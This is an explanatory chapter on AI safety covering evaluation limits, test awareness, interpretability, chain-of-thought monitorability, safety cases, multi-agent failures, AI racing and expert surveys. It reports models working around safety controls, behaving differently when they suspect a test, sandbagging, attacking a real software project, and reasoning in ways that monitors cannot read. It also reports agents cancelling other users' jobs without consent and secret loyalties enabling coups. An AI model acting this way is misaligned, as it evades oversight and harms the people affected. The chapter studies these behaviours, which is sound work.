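When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found cases in which the model worked around safety controls, usually to finish a task for the user. These made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. Even at a rate of 0.01%, a test with 1,000 trials would find no failures about 90% of the time.

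The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 1,000 trials consist of 20 scenarios with 50 slightly different wordings each, and the wording hardly matters, the test is closer to 20 trials. The limit then rises from 0.3% to about 14%.

Running more trials can't make up for differences between the test and real use. Suppose a model always fails in very long conversations, which make up 1% of its real use, and the testers try only short ones. The model would pass any number of trials and then fail 10 million times in a billion uses.

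### When a model suspects a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it classifies as real, and never in those it classifies as possible tests. If it classified 96% of test trials as possible tests, it would misbehave in only 0.2% of trials (5% of the remaining 4%). In ordinary use, if it classified every situation as real, it would misbehave 5% of the time, which is 25 times as often.

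A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it otherwise would, so for its November 2026 system card, Anthropic looked for cases in which the suspicion affected what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes the method. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript from the company's automated behavioural tests, and a judge then scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 1 meant no sign of test awareness, 2 to 5 meant that the evidence was weak or unconnected to anything the model did, and 6 or more meant that the evidence connected the awareness to a particular choice.

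Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. This measure is stricter than UK AISI's, which included cases where the model only considered that it might be in a test, so the two results are compatible.

cheema objects that the system card says little about whether test awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The direction isn't obvious. A model might behave better because it expects someone to grade it, or worse because it believes nobody real can get hurt, as Mythos 5 apparently did when it attacked a real software project in July 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

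Capability evaluations could have the same problem if a model deliberately did badly on them, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no instances of it.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If researchers could read a model's internal state, they would rely less on its behaviour in tests. A language model processes each token through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called *activations*, and each number comes from a unit called a *neuron*.

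Most neurons don't stand for a single concept, which makes models harder to understand. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic described a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

The usual explanation is that a network needs to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts share neurons, an arrangement researchers call *superposition*. Suppose a network with two neurons represents three concepts as the pairs (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are arrows 120 degrees apart. The first neuron responds to all three concepts, so its value alone can be ambiguous, but the pair of values identifies the concept when only one is present. Most concepts are absent from any given piece of text, so a large network can represent many this way with little confusion.

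A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that tries to undo the packing. It turns a list of activations *x* into a much longer list *f*, whose entries are called *features*, and then tries to rebuild *x* from them:

*f* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Df* + *c*

*E* and *D* are tables of adjustable numbers, *b* and *c* are adjustable lists, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each column of *D* is a direction in the space of activations, like one of the three arrows. Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce

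loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₘ)

The first term measures how far the reconstructed activations *x̂* are from the originals. The second is a penalty for using features, and λ sets its weight. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could reconstruct the activations using thousands of features at once, which would be no easier to interpret than the neurons. Training also has to fix the length of each column of *D*, because otherwise it could shrink the penalty by making every feature's value tiny and the columns of *D* very large.

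Suppose one description of a list of activations uses 40 features with a total strength of 60 and leaves an error of 2, while another uses 5 features with a total strength of 12 and leaves an error of 5. When λ is 0.1, the losses are 8 and 6.2, so training favours the shorter description. When λ is 0.01, they are 2.6 and 5.12, so it favours the longer one. There is no correct value of λ, so the features researchers find depend partly on the value they choose.

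Researchers guess what a feature represents by reading the passages where it is most active. They can then check the guess by turning the feature up or down and watching how the model's answers change.

### Successes and doubts in interpretability

A sparse autoencoder helped Miles Wang and colleagues find the "persona" activity behind emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a blind trial in which sparse autoencoders also helped. The researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, including things that reward models scored highly by mistake, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three discovered it.

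The three successful teams could examine the model's internals and its training data, while the fourth could only use the model from outside. This access seems to have helped, but the teams also searched the training data and questioned the model in unusual ways, so the trial can't show how much the sparse autoencoders contributed.

Other results from 2025 are less encouraging. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same data from the same model, changing only the random starting numbers. When the autoencoders had 131,000 features, only 30% of the features matched. If the features were simply the concepts the model uses, most of them should have appeared every time. They may still be useful, but they look more like one possible description of the activations than a list of the model's real parts.

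Researchers have also compared sparse autoencoders with simpler tools. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one thing, such as whether a statement is true. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes that used a sparse autoencoder's features with ordinary methods on 113 datasets. The features gave no consistent advantage, even when data were scarce or the labels contained errors. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion that year when it tried to detect harmful requests, and it made sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

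However, to build a probe, researchers need examples of what they want to detect. The teams in the blind trial didn't know what they were looking for, and a sparse autoencoder's list of features could give such teams a place to start. Sparse autoencoders therefore seem more useful for finding unexpected problems than for detecting known ones.

Companies already use interpretability alongside their behavioural tests. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, says that in about 29% of transcripts, internal evidence suggested the model privately considered that it might be in a test. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions to achieve a user's goals while its internal activity indicated awareness that the actions were wrong. Such findings can reveal things the model never wrote down, but they are hard to verify because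 researchers have no independent record of what a model was "aware" of.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text, called a *chain of thought*, is much easier to read than activations. It can reveal a plan before the model carries it out, so companies often have another model read it as a *monitor*. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

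Written reasoning is informative partly because models need it. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of calculation a model can do before it writes the next token. On a hard problem, the model can get past this limit by writing down an intermediate result and using it in the next step.

A model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%.

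Reasoning is still useful to a monitor. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues developed three kinds of test to measure how useful it is. One changes something in the prompt and checks whether the reasoning reflects the change. Another checks whether the reasoning shows the steps that led to the model's answer. The last checks whether the reasoning helps a monitor predict some property of the result, such as whether it is harmful. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read the reasoning did better than those that saw only the model's actions, and that longer reasoning was usually more informative.

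*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) recommended more research and investment in chain-of-thought monitoring but warned that it might be fragile. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected.

One of these properties is a model's need to write out its reasoning. UK AISI tested models on mathematics problems without letting them write any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, and competition mathematics may not be typical of other work. Still, if a model can do a task without writing, a monitor may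 not see the reasoning behind it.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, looked for the causes. They studied how well models reason without writing and how well models can control what their written reasoning contains. They found that unwritten reasoning improves as a base model's *perplexity* falls. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token:

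perplexity = exp(average of −log *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

Developers can't easily avoid this effect, because pretraining works by lowering perplexity. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the effect and asks every leading company to publish its own figures. Some changes to a network's design also improve unwritten reasoning. For example, a "looped" network can pass a token through the same layers several times, which adds computation without adding text. draganover cites reports that GPT-6 Astra works this way.

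Models also seem to be gaining control over their written reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling it, and that more training after pretraining made them worse. But Wang and colleagues' November study found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make them better. UK AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at following instructions about what to leave out of their reasoning, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. It tested models only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often they leave things out unprompted.

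Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these abilities are only indirect signs of a problem, since a model that could reason silently might still write everything down. But more direct tests also show a decline. According to OpenAI's system card for Astra, quoted in the LessWrong post *astra is hard to monitor*, the model's reasoning contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

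The decline may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. Their measure is *mutual information*, the amount by which reading the reasoning *C* reduces uncertainty about the output *Y*:

*I*(*C*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *C*)

*H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the output before reading the reasoning, and *H*(*Y* | *C*) is the uncertainty that remains after reading it. The training doesn't use a monitor's verdicts, so it doesn't reward a model for reasoning that happens to pass a monitor. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had been deliberately made less informative, and monitorability improved in all three. The training also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models whose reasoning had not been degraded. Nobody has yet shown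 that it would offset the effects of better pretraining in the largest models.

### Safety cases

A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI calls monitorability a "core pillar" of its safety cases, so a decline in monitorability would weaken those cases as well as the monitoring itself.

The claim has to be specific enough that evidence could count against it. For example, it could be that, in public use over the next six months and with its present classifiers, a model adds less than a one-in-10,000 chance of an attack that kills more than 1,000 people. "This model is safe" is too vague. The evidence might include test results, monitoring records and studies of the model's internals. There also has to be an argument for why that evidence supports the claim, including why the tests resemble real use. A thousand trials without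 a failure are evidence that a model fails less than 0.3% of the time in similar situations, but the chance of an attack also depends on who would attack, what else they would need and whether other safeguards would stop them.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, described four kinds of argument that developers could use:

| Argument | What it claims | Typical evidence | How it could fail |
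|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model can't cause the harm | Capability evaluations | Testers didn't get the best out of the model |
| Control | Safeguards would prevent the harm | Simulated attacks, trials of monitors | One fault disables several safeguards |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause the harm but won't | Propensity evaluations, interpretability | The model behaves differently outside tests |
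| Deference | A reliable AI adviser judges the model safe | The adviser's record | The adviser has similar faults |

As models become more capable, developers can no longer argue that their models are safe because they can't cause harm, and have to rely more on other arguments. Anthropic uses both kinds of argument in its decisions about biology. It argues that its models can't replace the experts needed for a new weapon, and that classifiers limit the help the models give with known weapons.

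Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a more elaborate argument about misalignment, based on eight claims. These include that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. The report also lists limitations, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

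Anthropic's third claim is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. It rests on four supporting claims, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how the company trained these models, and the results of its alignment tests. Each supports only a weaker conclusion, such as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

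Several weak pieces of evidence can support a strong conclusion if they are independent. Suppose the odds of hidden misalignment start at 1 to 1 and each of four pieces of evidence divides them by 3. The final odds are 1 to 81, or a probability of about 1%. But if all four depend on the same assumption, such as that models behave normally in tests, together they may lower the odds little more than one piece would, to about 1 to 3, or a probability of about 25%.

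New evidence should also change a safety case. In the August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain how its models behave.

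## Problems that arise between systems, companies and states

A safety case usually covers one developer's system. *Systemic risk* is harm that arises from many systems, companies or institutions acting together, and it can occur even if every model passes its own tests. For example, two agents may each do their assigned work well but miss a danger outside both assignments. Two companies may each cut corners only because they expect the other to.

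### Teams of agents with a shared goal

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running on the same model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge cost $500. The agents had a safety goal of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and a business goal of spending at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Meeting the safety goal required treating at least 27 patients, which raised the average cost to at least $1,445.

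Each team had eight coders and a project manager that divided the work into eight parts. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for the less capable Sonnet 4.6. But in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. Tests of a single agent, or of a team on one task, are therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave on another task.

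Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher once the analysis took these three behaviours into account. The link was weaker in the news task. Coders in a team tended to stay within their assigned parts, which is usually what developers want, but as a result, often nobody checked the whole program.

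Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write safety requirements for the whole system and give one coder the authority to change any part of it. The study covers only Anthropic's models. Its safety score also measures how cautiously agents balance two incompatible goals, so a low score doesn't necessarily indicate a malfunction. The important result is that the same model chose differently when it worked in a team.

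### Agents that serve different people

Agents may also work for people who want different things. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this in 77 scenarios where users shared a computing budget, a queue for software changes, a clinic's calendar or a group booking. It compared a single coordinator serving everyone with a team of agents, one for each user.

In the computing scenarios, between four and sixteen researchers each asked an agent to run jobs overnight, and the budget was too small to run every job. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value. Teams achieved 30% when the agents could message one another and 7% when they couldn't. Larger teams also left more work undone. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

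GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent, and runs where this happened usually scored higher. A good result for the group can therefore include behaviour that some members would object to.

Different remedies worked in different settings. Adding a team lead helped with the computing budget, but letting only a lead complete the purchase did not help with group bookings. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages worked better, rescuing 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46% for running them again. In the clinic, instructions to book urgent patients the same day and act on information from other callers raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. These remedies require someone with authority over the shared system, and there may be no such person when agents meet on the open internet.

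### Why companies race

Companies that develop AI also share risks but have no common manager. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), several teams compete to build a transformative AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins and avoids disaster with probability *s*, so taking more precautions makes a team less likely to cause a disaster if it wins, but also less likely to win. More teams and greater hostility between them can both increase the danger.

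A simplified example with two equally capable companies shows why they might race. Each chooses to be careful or fast:

- The winner earns 100 and the loser 20, but a disaster leaves both with nothing.
- If both choose the same pace, each wins half the time. If only one is fast, it wins 90% of the time.
- The chance of disaster is 5% if the winner was careful and 30% if it was fast.

If A is fast and B is careful, A's average payoff is 0.9 × 0.7 × 100 + 0.1 × 0.95 × 20, or about 65. The other payoffs follow in the same way:

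| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 57 each | A gets 22, B gets 65 |
| **A is fast** | A gets 65, B gets 22 | 42 each |

A earns more by being fast, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and earn 42 each, although each would earn 57 if both were careful.

The result depends on how dangerous speed is. If the other numbers stay the same, both companies prefer a careful race to a fast one whenever the fast winner's disaster risk is above 5%. Up to about 39%, however, neither will be careful even if it expects the other to be. Between 39% and 77%, each will be careful if it expects the other to be, so a credible promise could be enough to make both careful. Above 77%, a company does better by being careful even if its rival races. These calculations count only the companies' own losses. The public would also suffer in a disaster, so a pace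 that suits both companies could be too fast for everyone else.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found a similar pattern in a model where two companies can change speed at any time. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, only restraint is stable when it is high, and either can be stable in between. Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, had found that knowing more about rivals increases the danger. The difference probably arises because the teams in Armstrong's model choose a safety level only once, so they can't use the information to reward restraint or respond to cheating.

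There is some evidence that people behave as they do in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and they also reacted to their opponents' earlier choices. But company boards and governments face much larger stakes than these participants did.

Countries can face a similar problem. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would encourage secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could instead lead countries to a moratorium. Its model assumes that countries either pause completely or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe.

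### What changes when safety knowledge accumulates

Slowing down is more useful if researchers learn something in the extra time. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The monthly rate of catastrophe is

λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *v*] × e^(−*S*)

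Here *F* is capability, *v* is the speed at which it rises and *S* is accumulated safety knowledge. The *h* term is the danger of using a model of that capability, and the *k* term is the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research adds about 1.03 to *S*, which reduces the danger at every later capability level by 64%.

If companies develop AI more slowly, they reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but they also spend more months exposed to the danger of each model. If safety research produced no knowledge, slowing down would only add exposure and would therefore increase the risk in Gan's scenario.

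The table compares three racing companies with companies that follow a common rule, chosen to maximise their joint payoff:

| Scenario | Computing power used for capability research | Length of period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Separate choices, but no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
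| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The racing figures are inputs to the model. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% risk and the number of companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which based them on judgement. Gan also assumed that computing power doubles every six months and that the prize for winning makes up half of the industry's final value. Gan set the productivity of safety research to match another of the group's judgements, that regulation could cut the risk to about 40%, and set the value of a head start so that racing companies use half their computing power for capability research. The model shows what follows from these assumptions, and is not evidence that the risk is 75%. As Gan writes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard.

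In the model, competition can also undo part of the benefit of a safety measure. If every company had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the risk from racing would fall from 75% to 54%. The reduction would be limited partly because the companies would respond by putting all their remaining computing power into capability research, leaving none for customers.

### Attempts to slow the frontier

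In July 2026, employees of several competing AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to create "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They want the option of slowing down later but don't ask any company to slow down now. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

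More than 1,200 signatures show that the request has support within these companies. But because the signatories chose themselves, the statement can't show what share of AI researchers favours slowing down, as a representative survey could. The signatories may also want different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies "must coordinate to slow down the race", while Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause.

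In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so the companies still have an incentive to race.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei then announced that Anthropic had unilaterally delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main reasons were to better protect the model's weights and to improve its alignment, and Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

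Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2–3 days, because other research would continue. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. By the group's modelling, the 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up. Amodei and Lifland could both be right, since a delay can erase much of a company's lead without much changing when dangerous AI arrives.

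They disagree more about how much time safety research needs. Amodei opposes a general pause and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants an early pause, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international agreement.

### Concentration of power

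Competition and the centralisation of power are both in MIT's list of 24 risks, which experts have rated for severity. Reducing one can increase the other, since merging rival projects might end a race but would leave fewer people in control of the technology.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove an old check on power. Anyone who seizes a country needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. A leader who could replace them with obedient AI systems would need far fewer supporters. A company insider might also give models a secret loyalty, which would spread as governments and armies adopted the models. Researchers can look for such loyalties with methods like those in Anthropic's blind trial on hidden objectives. Developers can also train models to refuse to help with a coup, and governments can prevent any one official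 from controlling all the military's AI systems.

The main objection to the concern that AI could help someone seize power is that they would need a large lead in AI and the chance to use it. Courts, opposition parties and other countries would have capable AI too, partly because open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. This makes a takeover through better technology alone less likely. The objection applies less to a head of government who already commands the army and only needs AI to replace the people who might disobey.

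### Gradual loss of human influence

People could also lose influence without a coup or a rebellious AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on those people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of this work, institutions would have less reason to respond to what people want. Some governments funded by oil revenue already depend less on taxes, and so have less reason to seek their citizens' consent.

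Critics reply that people would still vote and own property, and that well-aligned assistants could warn them if they were losing control. On this view, people would give up their influence only if the AI systems were misaligned or their political institutions had already failed. But knowing about the problem may not be enough to stop it, because a company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, just as a careful AI developer may fall behind a faster one.

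The argument is hard to test because it doesn't require any single model to malfunction, and institutions may change slowly. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people and AI systems have in the economy, culture and politics, so that people can notice a decline in human influence while they can still reverse it.

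## Whether safety research gets enough priority: the AI Impacts surveys

How much safety researchers could learn during a slowdown depends partly on how many there are and how much support they get. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked AI researchers whether society gives safety research enough priority. In 2023, 70% said safety research should get more priority. The question is part of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which also covers when AI will reach various abilities and how it will affect the world.

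### Who answered

AI Impacts sends its surveys to people who have recently published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. In 2016 and 2022 it drew them from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) reports the 2016 number of respondents and response rate given below.

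| Round | Venues | Respondents | Response rate | Answered the question on safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 21% | 167 |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 17% | 263 |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% | 1,329 |

Choosing people by publication keeps the organisers from picking experts who agree with them. The resulting sample includes many people early in their careers (the median respondent had worked in their area for five years) and many who have never worked on safety. It leaves out policy researchers, and safety researchers who publish mainly on company websites and discussion forums.

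*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a 15% response rate for the 2023 survey. The researchers collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066. Of those addresses, 1,607 failed, and 2,778 of the remaining 18,459 people answered at least one question. In a trial with two groups of about 1,000 people, a $50 reward raised the response rate substantially, so the researchers offered it to everyone. They also sent an advance notice and several reminders.

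Grace and colleagues showed most questions to only a random share of respondents to keep the survey to about 16 minutes, so fewer than half answered the question on safety research, though nearly everyone who saw it did. Random assignment also let them give groups different versions of a question and measure how much the wording affected answers.

### What counted as safety research

The questionnaire defined AI safety research as work "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems" rather than at improving their capabilities. It set no minimum size of harm and, like the Center for AI Safety, excluded risk reductions that come simply from making systems more capable.

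Respondents also saw examples, which AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reproduces:

- making machine learning easier to interpret so that it is safer
- long-term existential risks from AI
- formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification
- policy research on how to maximise AI's public benefits

The policy example fits the definition badly because research on increasing benefits isn't mainly about reducing risk. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's otherwise similar definition would exclude it. None of the examples mentions misuse or the testing of dangerous capabilities, although the definition covers both.

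The definition also does not make clear whether the hundreds of people at AI companies who train commercial models to behave well are safety researchers. Respondents may think the field is already well staffed or tiny, depending on how many of these people they count.

In 2023, a random half of respondents saw a fifth example, about finding and reducing bias in AI models. The two halves' answers hardly differed, and the gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.56). Perhaps most respondents already counted work on bias as safety research, or they answered from a general impression and paid little attention to the examples.

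### Support for giving safety research more priority

Respondents said how much society should prioritise safety research compared with now. AI Impacts reported that a third chose "much more" in both 2022 and 2023, more than twice the share in 2016. The table combines these figures with Grace and colleagues' totals.

| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much more | Under 17% | About 33% | 34% |
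| More | Over 32% | About 35% | 36% |
| **More or much more** | **49%** | **68%** | **70%** |
| About the same, less or much less | 51% | 32% | 30% |

The last row for 2023 consists of 22% who said "about the same", 6% who said "less" and 2% who said "much less".

The 19-point rise between 2016 and 2022 is too large to be a sampling accident, since samples of 167 and 263 people would typically differ by about 5 points by chance. The 2-point rise from 2022 to 2023 could easily be chance. Including more venues in 2023 probably made little difference, since respondents from the two original conferences held very similar opinions to the full sample.

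AI Impacts drew a new sample each time, and the field grew quickly, so newcomers may account for part of the rise. The trend therefore doesn't show that individual researchers changed their minds. Someone who asked for "more" in 2016 was also comparing it with a much smaller safety field than someone who gave the same answer in 2023. By McAleese's rough count, the number of people working on AI safety grew considerably between 2022 and 2025. The questionnaire gave no figures for current spending or staff, so respondents had to rely on their own impressions.

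A 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues found a similar majority, but newer evidence is scarce. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 and promised the results "soon" in its *FAQ* (2025), posted in October 2025. As of May 2026, its blog had no newer post, so the latest published answers date from October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on another survey, in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In the 2023 ESPAI, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The two surveys' questions are too different to show how much opinion moved. Someone could also want slower development without wanting more safety research, or the reverse.

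### Russell's problem as a survey question

Other respondents considered Stuart Russell's 2014 account of the general problem that the boat-racing agent illustrated. Russell wrote that an AI system's objective may leave out something people care about. He also argued that capable systems will tend to keep themselves running and acquire resources.

Russell adds that when a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it can adjust, it will often push the others to extreme values. As he puts it, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". For example, a system that schedules a factory's work to maximise output and minimise cost might run the loudest machines all night beside a block of flats, because its objective doesn't include noise.

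AI Impacts then asked three questions about the problem. These are the 2023 answers, from between 1,274 and 1,322 people:

| Question | Lowest answer | | Middle answer | | Highest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an important problem? | Not a real problem: 5% | Not important: 9% | Moderately important: 32% | Very important: 41% | Among the most important in the field: 13% |
| How valuable is work on it today, compared with other AI problems? | Much less: 8% | Less: 22% | As valuable: 39% | More: 22% | Much more: 9% |
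| How hard is it, compared with other AI problems? | Much easier: 3% | Easier: 10% | As hard: 30% | Harder: 36% | Much harder: 21% |

The share of researchers who called the problem very important or among the most important rose from 39% in 2016 to 54%. The share who thought work on it was more valuable than work on other AI problems rose from about 8% to 31%. The 2022 answers followed the same pattern as those from 2023.

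Most respondents considered the problem very important and unusually hard, but fewer than a third thought it especially valuable to work on. These answers are compatible if respondents doubted the problem's *tractability*, which is how much progress further work is likely to produce, or if they thought researchers should wait until they can study the systems in question. The second reason has weakened since 2023, because researchers can now run experiments on agents that exploit badly chosen objectives.

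### Which scenarios worried researchers

In 2023, 1,345 respondents also rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The table lists the five most often rated "substantial" or "extreme", plus one about jobs for comparison.

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
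| AI helps dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |
| Near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless | 47% |

Each scenario received one of these two ratings from more than 30% of respondents. Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios by extreme concern, and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI whose goals were not set right came seventh. Four of the top five involve people using AI to harm or control others, or AI widening existing inequalities.

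However, the ratings are a poor guide to research priorities. As Grace and colleagues point out, a scenario could rate highly because it seems likely, because it seems disastrous, or both. Respondents also didn't say whether research could help. Someone might be very worried about deepfakes and still think the solution has to come from the police or newspapers.

### How wording changes estimates of extinction

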